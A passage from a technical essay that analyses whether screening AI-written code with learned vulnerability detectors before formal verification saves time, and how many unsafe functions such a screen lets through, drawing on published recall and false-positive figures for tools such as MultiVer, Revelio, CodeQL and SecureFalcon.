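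Earlier researchers had automatically tested the specifications on generated inputs and flagged only 18 entries as defective. *WybeCoder* (2026), which presents a system that writes and proves programs in a more conventional style, also corrected several CLEVER specifications when translating the benchmark, including some that no program could satisfy.

The audit found the errors largely because the agents attempted proofs, and a failed proof can expose a bad specification as well as a bad program. When an agent could not prove its own specification equivalent to the reference, it had to say why. It often argued that the reference contradicted the English description, sometimes giving a counterexample.

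In another 13 problems, the English could reasonably be read two ways, and the agent and the human author chose different readings, so neither specification was wrong. Better provers will not settle these cases, because somebody has to decide what the function is meant to do.

How much of this applies to the screen-then-verify design depends on the property being verified. For "no write outside an array", CBMC or a sanitizer generates the assertions automatically, so there is little room for a weak or mistaken postcondition. Someone or something still has to supply the assumptions about how other code will call the function, and a wrong assumption can hide a real bug, as it does in the stream library. A team that also wants proof that the code does its job risks specification errors like the 80 in CLEVER.

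Faults can also lie in the software that a verified program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use.

### What cheaper proofs do to the screen's saving

The screen saves (1 − f)·v − s seconds per function, where v is the average time for a formal check, so it saves less as v falls. The table below repeats the running example with faster checks. The last column adds the 1,000,000 seconds of shared specification work assumed earlier.

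| Time per check | Check everything | Screen, then check | Time saved | Saving as a share of the total, with specification work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 1,000,000 s | 126,000 s | 874,000 s | 44% |
| 10 s | 100,000 s | 21,600 s | 78,400 s | 7% |
| 2 s | 20,000 s | 12,320 s | 7,680 s | 0.8% |
| 1 s | 10,000 s | 11,160 s | −1,160 s | −0.1% |

With ten-second checks, even a screen that took no time would save only 8% of the total, because most of the total now goes to specifications, which the screen does not reduce. The screen would still miss 20 functions, however fast the checks became.

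This reasoning assumes that the kind of proof stays the same. If a team switches from a bounded checker to agent-written proofs, v may well rise, because an agent has to find each proof before a kernel can check it. The screen would then save more work per function, at least until such proofs take less work. Specifications may also come to need less work. Lim and colleagues generated their harnesses automatically and needed only light inspection before accepting them. If specification work fell as fast as checking time, the screen would save the same percentage of a much smaller total. The errors in CLEVER suggest that human review will be the slow part.

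Skipping checks also removes some chances to discover that a specification is wrong. If the screen passes a function, nobody attempts the proof that might have failed and exposed the error.

Whole-program proofs leave the screen even less to skip. The theorems that Anthropic and Theorem generate are about a complete executable, so the prover cannot leave out a function that the harness calls just because the screen considered it safe. The choice is whether to prove the whole program or none of it. Suppose a program contains 20 functions, each with the 11.6% chance of being flagged from the running example, and a single flag is enough to send the program to the prover. If the flags are independent, the share of programs that need a proof is

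1 − (1 − 0.116)²⁰ ≈ 91.5%

The screen would then avoid fewer than one proof in ten. Real flags probably cluster in certain programs, which would leave more programs with no flags. A team could recover the larger saving by proving functions separately, but it would need the extra contracts and checks described earlier.

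## What does a clean result mean once unflagged code goes unchecked?

VeriFast, a sound checker from KU Leuven, ends a successful run with the message "0 errors found". *Featherweight VeriFast* (2015) outlines a proof that if a simplified version of the tool reports no errors, no execution of the program accesses unallocated memory.

A screen-then-verify pipeline can also finish a batch of 10,000 functions with no errors outstanding, but most of those functions never reached the checker.

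### What the screen would have to guarantee

Because the checker is sound, an unsafe function can be accepted only if the screen fails to flag it. The whole pipeline is therefore sound if and only if the screen flags every unsafe function it will ever receive.

Perfect recall on a test set does not establish that unflagged code is safe. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) describes a small model that reached 100% recall at spotting weaknesses in Python code. Its developers had built a dataset of 500 examples, so it is unclear how the model would perform on the next 10,000 functions.

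If someone proved that a screen never misses, every unflagged function would be safe, and the screen would itself be a sound checker. The slower tool behind it would only have to sort out the false alarms. The range analysis described earlier could serve as such a screen.

A screen like that has to flag some safe code. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It states that no algorithm can decide, correctly for every program, a non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. For example, any code q that stays within its own arrays can be followed by a write to `a[8]`, where `a` has eight cells. The combined function is unsafe exactly when q finishes, because only then does it reach the bad write. A screen that always answered, and flagged all the unsafe functions and no others, would therefore solve the halting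 problem by determining whether any given q finishes, which no algorithm can do.

The theorem doesn't determine how many safe functions a screen must flag, so it doesn't rule out a screen with no misses and few false alarms on the code that agents actually write. It also assumes unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has finitely many states. Even so, a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, too many to try one by one.

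The larger obstacle is that a learned screen comes without a proof that every function scoring below the threshold is safe. Such a proof would have to show that the faulty version of `put`, which differs from the corrected version by one character, always scores above the threshold, and that every other unsafe function anyone could write does too.

### From "none" to "about 20"

Without that proof, some unsafe code gets through. With prevalence p and recall r, the share of all functions that are unsafe and still pass is

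p × (1 − r)

In the running example, this residual is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 20 functions in 10,000. A stronger checker wouldn't reduce it, because the checker doesn't appear in the formula.

If every function in the batch had been proved never to write outside an array, a programmer could rely on any of them. An unflagged function without a proof still has a 20 in 8,840 chance of making such a write, or about 0.23%, compared with 2% before screening. This is an improvement, but the chance that a program contains at least one miss rises with its size. If misses are independent, that chance is 18% for a program of 100 functions and 86% for one of 1,000.

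The next table shows how high recall would have to be for "no unsafe functions" to be likely to be true of the whole batch of 10,000. It keeps prevalence at 2% and again assumes independence.

| Recall | Expected misses | Chance that the batch has none |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | about 2 in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 14% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Even the last row is uncertain, because it depends on estimates of recall and prevalence that a team has to make from a sample of code.

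Repairs can push the number of misses above the formula's estimate. The checker sends 180 unsafe functions back to the coding agent, which edits and resubmits them. Suppose half of all repairs fail, and the screen treats each new version as a new function. The screen then passes 9 of the 90 functions that are still unsafe after one attempt. Further rounds bring the extra misses to about 16, on top of the original 20. Sending every later version of a flagged function to the checker prevents this.

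### Proofs that depend on unchecked code

The 20 missed functions can also undermine proofs of other functions. Here is a pair in which one calls the other:

```c
/* requires n > 0; ensures 0 <= result and result < n */
int pick(int key, int n) {
    return key % n;
}

void record(int key, int v) {
    static int a[8];
    a[pick(key, 8)] = v;
}
```

The function `pick` should turn any key into a valid array position, and the comment above it is its contract. Suppose the screen flags `record`, which writes to an array with no visible bounds check, and passes `pick`, which doesn't access an array. The checker then verifies `record` using `pick`'s contract. The call supplies 8 for `n`, as the contract requires, so the result must lie between 0 and 7. The write therefore stays inside the array, and the checker reports a proof.

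But in C, `-3 % 8` is −3, so `record(-3, 5)` writes to `a[-3]`, 12 bytes before the start of the array if integers take 4 bytes each. The checker correctly proved that `record` is safe *if* `pick` keeps its contract, but nobody checked whether it does. One run of the checker on `pick` would have produced a negative key as a counterexample.

The example also shows that the count of misses depends on what "unsafe" means. If the only requirement is "no write outside an array", `pick` is safe because it makes no writes. It counts as a miss only if "unsafe" includes breaking a contract, and a screen trained on functions with known security flaws may have learned little about contracts.

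A checker that reads the body of `pick` instead of relying on its contract would find the fault while checking `record`. But it would then be verifying unflagged code, so the screen would save less.

In the running example, nearly every proof is conditional in this way. The screen sends only 11.6% of functions to the checker. If a flagged function calls five others, and flags are independent, the chance that all five get their own check is 0.116⁵, or about 2 in 100,000. Most of the unchecked functions are safe, so most of the proofs still hold. But if each proved function reaches 50 others, directly or through further calls, about 9.5% of the proofs, or roughly 110 of the 1,160 in the batch, depend on at least one missed function. The pipeline's output would not show which ones.

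Faults can also spread in ways other than broken contracts. In *Sound Modular Verification of C Code Executing in an Unverified Context*, Agten, Jacobs and Piessens (2015) describe a proved function that copies a list, calls an unverified function to sort the copy, and returns the median. The proof also establishes that the original list keeps its values, but C lets code write to any address it can compute, so a faulty sort could overwrite the original list instead of the copy. An unverified caller can also do damage by passing in an invalid address. As far as they knew, every soundness result for verifiers that check C one module at a time assumed that the whole program had been verified, so they say the guarantees no longer hold if even one module is unverified.

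Such an error may not show where it happened. The program can keep running after the bad write and crash later inside a proved function, where a programmer would least expect a crash.

Studies of real verified software have found bugs in these unproved parts. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. Over more than eight months, the study found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of code connecting the proved part to the network and disk, and the other five were in specifications and verification tools. For instance, one server crashed when a single read from the network returned only part of a client's request.

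The verified zlib implementation mentioned earlier shows the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports 105 million fuzzing runs without a memory error in the application code. But nobody had verified the module that reads ZIP archives. It reads a file size from the archive's header and requests that much memory without checking the size first, so a 156-byte file can crash the program if its header gives a size in exabytes. A larger false size triggers the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.

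These are a handful of systems, and the three that Fonseca's group studied were research prototypes, but they suggest that proved code has few faults and that faults tend to occur in the code around it. In those three systems, the connecting parts where the bugs were found were typically a few hundred lines long, whereas in the running example 88.4% of all functions are unproved.

Runtime checks can limit some of the damage. Agten and his co-authors convert contracts into ordinary C code that runs whenever control passes between verified and unverified code. In the example above, the check would test the value `pick` returned and stop the program before the bad write. Their method also takes a checksum of the verified module's memory before each call to unverified code and compares it afterwards. Because a memory error could corrupt the checksum too, they keep the module's private data in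 protected memory, which needs support from the processor or a hypervisor.

The slowdown was below 4% for real applications, but it depends on where the boundary between proved and unproved code lies. A screen scatters proved functions among unproved ones, so control would cross that boundary often.

Languages that prevent code from inventing memory addresses make this easier. *SecRef* (Andrici, Ahman and colleagues, 2025) uses one such language, F\*. In its example, a verified grading program runs a student's unverified sorting function. The program labels each piece of data as private or shareable, and a machine-checked proof guarantees that the student's code can't alter the private grade. After the sort returns, a runtime check tests whether the list is in order.

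Both methods protect the proved functions. They don't make the unproved ones correct, and a failed check still stops the program.

### Can security work tolerate a known rate of misses?

Livshits co-wrote a defence of deliberate unsoundness in 2015. By 2026 Livshits was arguing that AI-written code needs hard guarantees.

The later paper objects to using AI-based checkers and attackers to secure code written by another AI system, because both the checking and the writing are probabilistic. The most important vulnerabilities tend to be rare and to depend on long chains of conditions. A defender with a fixed budget will miss many of them, while an attacker with a stronger model, better hardware or more patience can keep looking. One of the paper's examples is a training method that raised the share of secure programs from 59% to 92%, a large gain that still left 8% insecure.

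Part of this argument doesn't apply to a screen. Livshits writes that for an automated attacker, "not found" often just means "not reached", because no search covers every possible run of a program. A screen, however, reads every function, and its misses come from misjudging code it has seen.

The point about attackers applies better. The 0.2% residual describes a function drawn at random, but attackers can run a checker on all the code that the defender skipped. In the running example this takes 8,840 × 100 = 884,000 seconds, or about 246 hours on one processor core, which would cost about $20 at 8 cents an hour. An attacker would need the source code, would have to guess some of the assumptions about inputs, and might find that some faults are harmless. Even so, finding the misses would cost an attacker only the small amount that the defender saved by skipping the checks.

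The paper also warns that code which withstands today's models may not withstand next year's. A proof stays valid as long as the code and the assumptions stay the same. A team can rescreen old code with a better model, which takes only 10,000 seconds here, but the missed functions stay in use until then.

Livshits does not advocate verifying everything, and expects formal methods to work badly when developers must confirm specifications and judge unclear results, since many accept whatever the AI system produces. Livshits prefers hard constraints imposed during code generation, such as a compulsory bounds check before each array access. If `put` had such a check, nobody would need to know the screen's recall for out-of-bounds errors.

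One argument for tolerating misses is that practical program analysis tools already do. *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), a manifesto by Livshits and nine others, states that its authors knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool without deliberate unsound choices. For example, JavaScript's `eval` runs text as code. A sound analysis would have to assume that `eval` might do anything, which would make the results too vague to use, so a practical tool may treat it as doing nothing. The manifesto calls a tool *soundy* if it is mostly sound "with specific, well-identified unsound choices", and asks researchers to say what those choices are and how much they matter. It lists security analyses among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness.

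A defender of screen-then-verify could call skipping unflagged code one more engineering compromise. The compromise is attractive if the alternative is to verify nothing, because it cuts the number of unsafe functions from 200 to 20.

But the design doesn't meet the manifesto's definition. If a tool ignores `eval`, its users can search their code for `eval` and inspect each use, but a team can't search for unsafe functions that the screen missed, because identifying them requires the checks the screen was meant to avoid. The only exception the team can state precisely is "all unflagged functions", which covers 88.4% of the code. The manifesto criticizes this kind of caveat, where a tool is sound except for features that appear in almost every real program.

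Sound checkers have weaknesses too, but people can usually list them. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a nonsensical proof. For one text operation, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string while the compiled code returned the whole text, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. The bug was not in Lean's kernel, and Lean's command for printing a theorem's axioms showed that this proof also relied on the compiler. Leip lists the conditions behind the x86 proof, including a specific processor model and an operating system on which memory requests never fail. A reader can compare such a list with the machine that will run the program.

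Lecture slides by Smaragdakis, who co-wrote the manifesto, describe a standard that suits a screen better. This standard, "empirical soundness", means measuring how unsound an analysis is and bringing that figure close to zero. By that standard, a team could defend a screen with high recall if the team had measured the recall on code like its own and published the result.

An accurate report on the running example would state that 1,160 functions have proofs, 180 of them after repair, and name the unproved functions that each proof depends on. It would also state that the other 8,840 were accepted on a score alone, and that about 20 of those are probably unsafe. Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people already mean many different things by "formally verified". Calling this batch "formally verified" would hide that most of its code has no proof.

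## How often do learned detectors miss unsafe code?

The estimate of 20 missed functions assumes a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. None of the detectors described below achieves both.

Early detectors scored well on their own datasets and badly on other code. VulDeePecker's recall fell from 0.84 on its developers' data to 0.14 on ReVeal, a dataset of functions from real projects. PrimeVul, a 2024 dataset, has stricter labels and no duplicates shared between training and test code. One model with 7 billion parameters had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 68.26% on an older dataset, BigVul, but 3.09% on PrimeVul. Risse and colleagues questioned the task of judging functions in isolation, because they found that a single function often lacks the context needed to judge it.

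A short function shows the problem:

```c
static int a[8];

void set(unsigned i, int v) {
    a[i] = v;
}
```

Suppose a function `set` writes to index `i` of an 8-element array without checking `i`. It stays within the array if every caller passes an `i` below 8, but writes outside it if one caller passes 8. The text of `set` is the same in both programs, so a screen that reads only that text must give both the same score and will be wrong about one of them. More training can't fix this. A sound checker avoids this error because it uses a specification of what callers may pass. A team could give the screen the same specification, or the calling code, but it would then have more to read for each function.

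### Vulnerable code and its repaired version

In *MultiVer*, Rajan (2026) tested a detector designed for high recall. Four agents check each piece of Python code for security flaws, incorrect behaviour, poor performance and bad style. The system combines simple pattern matching with calls to Claude Opus 4.5, and flags the code if the security agent or the correctness agent raises a warning. The test used 100 vulnerable samples from published Python packages and 102 samples of fixed code, all from the PyVul benchmark.

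MultiVer missed 18 of the vulnerable samples and flagged 86 of the fixed ones. Seven of the misses involved functions that clean up untrusted input and look safe but fail in unusual cases. Detecting another six required specialist knowledge of cryptography. The other five flaws spanned several files, so the code the agents had did not contain the whole flaw.

A screen with a recall of 82% and a false positive rate of 85% would flag 8,494 of the 10,000 functions in the running example and miss 36 unsafe ones. Screening and checking would take 859,400 seconds, about 14% less than checking everything. If the team skipped the same number of functions at random, it would expect to miss only 30 unsafe ones.

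Those totals assume that screening takes one second per function, but MultiVer takes about 55 seconds and costs $0.46 per sample. Requests can run in parallel, so the price matters more than the delay. Screening the batch with MultiVer would cost $4,600, while formally checking all of it would cost about $22 at 8 cents per core-hour.

Rajan argues that high recall is worth many false alarms, because a false alarm costs only review time and a miss can lead to a breach. But in Rajan's results for three versions of the system, the false positive rate rises almost in step with recall:

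| Version | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote of the four agents | 37.7% | 35.3% |
| Any security or correctness warning | 82.7% | 85.0% |
| The same, without retrieving similar examples | 92.0% | 94.1% |

In each version, the two rates differ by at most 2.5 percentage points. The settings change how much code the system flags, but do little to make it flag vulnerable samples more often than other samples.

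A much older model did better after training on labelled examples. Rajan cites figures from PyVul's creators showing that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had a recall of 81.3% and a precision of 63.9%. On a test set split evenly between vulnerable and fixed code, this implies a false positive rate of about 46%. In the running example, the model would flag about 4,660 functions and miss 37 unsafe ones. Skipping the same number of functions at random would miss 107. If the model took one second per function, it would also cut the total time by about half.

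Fixed code is particularly hard to distinguish from the unsafe original. In Rajan's example, `get_url()` and `get_safe_url()` may differ by a single validation call. MultiVer would probably flag fewer than 85% of the safe functions in a codebase, since most are not repaired versions of unsafe ones. But array errors can be just as subtle, and a screen that can't distinguish the faulty `put` from the corrected one can catch the faulty version only by flagging both.

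MultiVer also found 111 of the 121 vulnerable samples in SecurityEval, a synthetic benchmark. We can conclude little from this 91.7% recall without a false positive rate.

### Detectors that can read a whole project

A detector with access to the whole project can look up a function's callers. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared five specialised detectors built on language models with two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, and four traditional analysers. The comparison used 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types in C, C++ and Java.

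The general agents had the highest recall but still struggled with complex code. Both learned and traditional tools performed worse because they had incomplete information about what the functions they encountered do. Detection improved substantially when the researchers supplied precise descriptions of a project's own functions. These descriptions resemble the contracts that a modular checker needs, so a team that has already written contracts could reuse them in the screen.

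Li and colleagues also ran the tools on 24 active open-source projects and labelled a sample of 6,442 warnings with help from Codex, checking some of the labels by hand. They classed 5,896 of the warnings, or about 92%, as false. Most often, in 3,734 cases, the tools had misclassified a point in the program, such as a place where untrusted data enters or could do harm. In another 861, they had failed to track what happens across function calls.

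A tool could still work as a screen even if 92% of its warnings are false. In the running example, 84% of the screen's warnings are false, but it still avoids most of the checks. The false positive rate matters more, but it can't be calculated from a sample of warnings alone because it depends on how much safe code the tools passed.

Cost and running time may be bigger obstacles. The most expensive scan of a single project cost $1,247.66, and the slowest took 4,638 minutes, more than three days. These scans used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4 respectively, both of which are old models.

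In *REVELIO*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the recall of their own system, Revelio, with that of three general coding agents on 100 C and C++ projects, each with one known memory-safety vulnerability. In Revelio, a cheap model reads the code and suggests possible flaws, and a stronger model tries to write an input that triggers each of the highest-ranked ones. Revelio reports a flaw only if a sanitizer catches the error when the program runs on that input.

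| System | Known vulnerabilities found | All confirmed vulnerabilities | Invalid reports | Cost per confirmed vulnerability | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) | 69% | 175 | 0% | $9.10 | $15.90 |
| Claude Code (mainly Claude Opus 4.7) | 53% | 55 | 49% | $16.20 | $8.90 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 39% | 39 | 60% | $8.96 | $3.50 |
| Sorcar (Claude Opus 4.7) | 31% | 31 | 28% | $6.27 | $1.90 |

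The last column is the cost per vulnerability times the number found, divided by 100 projects. Hou and colleagues describe the costs as similar, which is roughly true per vulnerability, but the systems that found more vulnerabilities also cost more per project.

Spending doesn't explain the whole difference. In a smaller comparison, the researchers ran Sonnet 4.6 on the same task with a plain prompt and then inside Revelio's fixed workflow. Recall rose from 60% to 80%, while the total cost rose only from about $100 to $118.

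A screen with Revelio's recall would miss 62 of the 200 unsafe functions in the running example, and one with Claude Code's recall would miss 94. Both may miss more in practice, because the researchers told every system which file contained the vulnerability, as scanning whole projects would have cost too much. The hint probably helped the general agents more than Revelio, which normally goes through every source file anyway.

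Revelio makes no false reports because of the sanitizer, but relying on it may also lower recall. If the stronger model can't write an input that triggers a real flaw, the system doesn't report the flaw. A screen in front of a sound checker could skip this step and flag everything the cheap model suggests. The 69% figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't measure the recall of those suggestions or how much safe code they cover.

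The researchers conclude that, if their benchmark is representative, agents are close to solving memory-safety detection. A 69% detection rate is impressive for finding bugs in existing software, where every bug found is a gain, but it is poor for a screen, which lets the other 31% into the codebase without further checks.

A detector can also miss vulnerable code that never reaches its model. In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, Evron (2026) warns that the steps that select code for a model can drop such code without notice.

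### Finding logic bugs with and without a stated rule

Sanitizers can catch memory errors but rarely catch *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks one of its own implicit rules without crashing. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* compared four ways of using language models to find them. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that the test set contained 21 bugs that developers had already fixed. The bugs came from the database SQLite, the compression libraries zstd and brotli, and the image library image-png. The researchers ran each method three times on each bug, using the model Mythos 5.

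Agents reviewing the code found 11 of the 21 bugs, a miss rate of 48%. The model found 8 when it tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct, with each failure indicating a possible bug.

When the researchers also told the model which rule the code broke, review found 20 of the 21 bugs and proof attempts found all of them. With the same hint, symbolic execution, which explores a program's paths using symbols instead of specific inputs, found 13. Fuzzing with checks written by the model found one.

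Knowing the rule therefore mattered much more than the choice between review and proof. This is encouraging for screen-then-verify, because the checker needs a stated property anyway, and a team can give the same property to the screen. However, the hint in the test named the one rule that the bug broke. A team would have to list every rule that matters, without knowing which, if any, a function breaks.

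A method that misses one bug in eight would find all 21 bugs about 6% of the time, so finding all 21 doesn't establish that recall is near 100%.

Newer models do better without hints. Antipov reports that Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 5.5 found 13, and Mythos 5.2 found 15 and missed six (29%). Newer models have memorized some of the old bugs, which may explain part of the gain.

Proof attempts have also found bugs outside the test set. Tolmach and Klaus recount that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus credit the formalisation because it forces people and models to reason explicitly about behaviour and assumptions. An anecdote can't show whether an ordinary review would have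 found the same bugs.

Anthropic also used the proof method on the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks whether small programs are safe to run in the kernel, and found more than 100 violations of correctness. In one of them, the verifier wrongly applied a rule about null pointers to a 32-bit comparison, and so accepted programs with a dangerous memory read. A checker with faults like this isn't sound, so it can accept unsafe code even when a screen has flagged that code.

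### How fixed analysers compare

A team could also screen code with a conventional static analyser, which applies human-written rules and so needs no training data. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran several releases of CodeQL and Infer, and one version of Semgrep, on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects from 2016 to 2025. Half of the snapshots were vulnerable and half were fixed. They counted a snapshot as flagged if the tool reported anything in the files that the fix changed.

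The table below applies their rates to the running example, with the two learned detectors from the Python benchmark for comparison. The last column gives the expected number of misses if a team chose the same number of functions at random to leave unchecked.

| Tool | Vulnerable code flagged | Fixed code flagged | Unsafe functions missed, of 200 | Missed with random skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
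| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% | 186 | 185 |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% | 159 | 157 |
| Infer 1.2 | 10.2% | 5.1% | 180 | 190 |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 107 | 104 |
| MultiVer | 82% | 85% | 36 | 30 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | about 46% | 37 | 107 |

The comparison is rough because the C and C++ rates are for the changed files in a snapshot, not for single functions. Still, on this kind of test, CodeQL and Semgrep do no better than random skipping. CodeQL's recall and false positive rate both nearly tripled between the 2021 and 2026 releases.

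Infer 1.2 flagged vulnerable snapshots twice as often as fixed ones, but it still missed about 90% of the vulnerable ones. The next release, Infer 1.3, flagged 8.5% of vulnerable snapshots and 8.9% of fixed ones.

Learned detectors usually have higher recall than fixed analysers. On PyVul, CodeQL found 10.8% of the vulnerabilities and Bandit, a security scanner for Python, found 5.3%. In an earlier study by Lipp and colleagues, cited by Hou and colleagues, leading analysers missed 47% to 80% of known vulnerabilities in C. But MultiVer shows that a detector can have higher recall without being better at telling vulnerable code from fixed code. Some learned detectors can tell the two apart. At the rates given earlier for PrimeVul, VulnLens would miss 35 unsafe functions in the running example, compared with 135 under random skipping.

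People can often explain why a fixed analyser missed a defect, which is an advantage over learned detectors. The genuine misses that Tang and colleagues examined happened because no rule described the defect or because the code never reached the analysis. A team can add a missing rule, but it can't find out which defects a learned model overlooks by reading the model's weights.

That advantage depends on noticing when a run goes wrong. Semgrep reported every run as successful, but 79% of the cases had warnings about timeouts or code it could not parse.

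### What known bugs can't show

All these recall figures come from bugs that somebody found and fixed. Tang and colleagues point out that undiscovered vulnerabilities have no labels, so past cases can't directly measure how well a tool finds new ones.

Undiscovered bugs are common even in well-tested code. Hou and colleagues ran Revelio on seven projects that had each been fuzzed continuously for five to eight years, and it found 19 new vulnerabilities for about $300. One had been in OpenEXR, an image library, for ten years. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that the compiler had a bug for more than seven years that let supposedly safe code read freed memory.

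A benchmark can contain more unknown bugs than known ones. In the 100-project test, Revelio found 69 of the known vulnerabilities and confirmed 106 others, even though its cheap model searched for flaws only in the files containing the known ones. In the logic-bug test, the models found 316 bugs beyond the chosen 21. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of these, leaving 127 to report.

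Detectors may perform very differently on unlabelled bugs than on labelled ones. Claude Code found 53 of the known vulnerabilities in Revelio's test but only two others, while Codex and Sorcar found no others. Claude Code and Codex made about one report per project, so they may have stopped looking after the first apparent flaw. A screen, however, has to judge every function.

Unlabelled bugs can make recall look much better than it is. Suppose the 200 unsafe functions in the running example are only the known ones, and another 100 are wrongly labelled safe. If the screen flags 180 of the known ones but only 30 of the others, its measured recall is still 90%, but its true recall is 210 out of 300, or 70%, and it misses 90 unsafe functions instead of 20.

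Existing labels are also noisy. Developers sometimes fix a vulnerability in several steps, so the same version of the code can be labeled as fixed after one change and as vulnerable before the next. Tang and colleagues found 256 records with this conflict and excluded them from their scores.

A tool can score well without finding the labelled vulnerability. The 2021 release of CodeQL had a perfect F1 score on 2019 code from HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, but its alerts were in a different file from the fix. Among the largest drops in score that the researchers examined, only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620 Infer findings touched a line that the fix changed. Conversely, if a tool finds a different, real defect in fixed code, the scoring counts it as a false alarm.

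Published results for the strongest models often leave out recall. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and that reviewers confirmed over 90% of 1,752 findings rated high or critical. That percentage is the precision for those findings and doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities Mythos missed.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* raises a similar objection to another set of Mythos results, which omit how often the model wrongly flagged safe code. It adds that when researchers tested similar models, the ones that detected nearly every real bug also reported plausible-sounding flaws in patched, correct code, as MultiVer did.

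Measuring recall on known bugs could make it look too high or too low. It could look too high because bugs that somebody has already found may be easier to detect than undiscovered ones, and because the fixes may have been in a model's training data. Hou and colleagues checked for memorisation by testing on ten vulnerabilities disclosed after every model they used had been released. Revelio again had the highest recall, so memorisation probably doesn't explain its lead.

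However, bugs that survive for years in mature projects may be harder to spot than ordinary slips in new code, such as the wrong comparison in `put`. People wrote most of the code in these tests, so the rates may not apply to AI-written code.

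## What happened where learned filters were joined to costly checks?

A direct test of the screen-then-verify design would put a learned screen in front of a sound checker and report both the time saved and the bugs missed. None of the systems below does this, nor do any of the hybrids in the 2025 survey by Tihanyi and colleagues. In those hybrids, language models write properties, suggest invariants or repair code, but they don't select which code gets checked.

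The tests closest to screening code before formal verification put a learned filter in front of a fuzzer, inside an analyser that is not fully sound, or between an analyser and the people who review its alarms. In each case the filter saved time or effort but missed real bugs.

### SecureFalcon, a classifier trained on a checker's verdicts

The model in *SecureFalcon* looks most like the screen in the proposed design. Ferrag, Battah and colleagues (2023) wanted it to be fast enough to warn programmers about vulnerable C and C++ code as they type. They trained it on FormAI, a collection of C programs that a language model wrote and ESBMC labelled. They added FalconVulnDB, which combines several public datasets, because FormAI has no code from real projects and ESBMC can't detect some kinds of flaw, such as SQL injection.

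The model classifies code as vulnerable or not with 94% accuracy, and Ferrag and colleagues describe its running time on an ordinary processor as "instant". By contrast, when they ran ESBMC on a short program with two nested loops of a million iterations each, it took more than seven hours.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how many bugs a screen would miss. If half of the test code were vulnerable, a screen with 94% accuracy could have any recall from 88% to 100%. In the running example, a screen with recall in that range would miss between 0 and 24 functions.

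Ferrag and colleagues suggest that combining a language model with a bounded model checker could speed up detection. A later survey, which shares four authors with the SecureFalcon paper, covers both SecureFalcon and ESBMC but reports no experiment that runs one before the other.

The survey's two small test programs show why a learned screen is attractive. Three chat models wrongly reported an overflow in the first, which ESBMC cleared in under a second. The second would take ESBMC 12.7 hours, but a language model can easily recognise it as safe. A screen that behaved this way would waste almost no checking time on the first program and avoid the long run on the second. But the nested-loop program contains a real overflow, so a good screen would flag it and the checker would still need seven hours to confirm the fault.

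Training on a checker's verdicts also has drawbacks. Dantas and colleagues note that ESBMC checked the FormAI programs only up to a fixed bound, so a program labelled safe may still fail beyond it. If ESBMC runs out of time on a program, it produces no verdict, so a model trained this way would have the fewest examples of slow programs, where skipping the check would save the most time.

The second collection creates a different problem. Suppose the model flags a function for SQL injection and the pipeline sends it to ESBMC, which may prove that the function has no memory errors. The pipeline would then accept the function with the injection flaw still there.

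### Skipping smart contracts before fuzzing

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. *xFuzz* (Xue, Ye and colleagues, 2021) presents a fuzzer for them that uses a classifier to choose which parts of the code to test. It looks for *reentrancy*, in which a contract sends money before it updates the recipient's balance, so the recipient can call back and withdraw the same money again. It also looks for unsafe use of *delegatecall*, an instruction that runs another contract's code with access to the caller's data.

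To get training labels, Xue and colleagues ran three static analysers on 100,139 contracts, combined the results, and checked the reported flaws by hand. They then compared several classifiers and chose one with 26% precision and 95% recall over another with 66% precision and 48% recall, because they wanted to discard harmless contracts without losing vulnerable ones.

They report that the filter removes about 80% of the non-vulnerable contracts. A screen with these rates would flag 21% of the functions in the running example and miss 10 of the 200 unsafe ones, half as many as the assumed screen misses.

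However, the 95% is a share of the flaws that the static analysers had already reported, so flaws that all three overlooked don't count as misses. On 78,499 new contracts, the classifier caught 75% to 92% of the genuine flaws that each analyser reported, depending on the analyser and the type of flaw.

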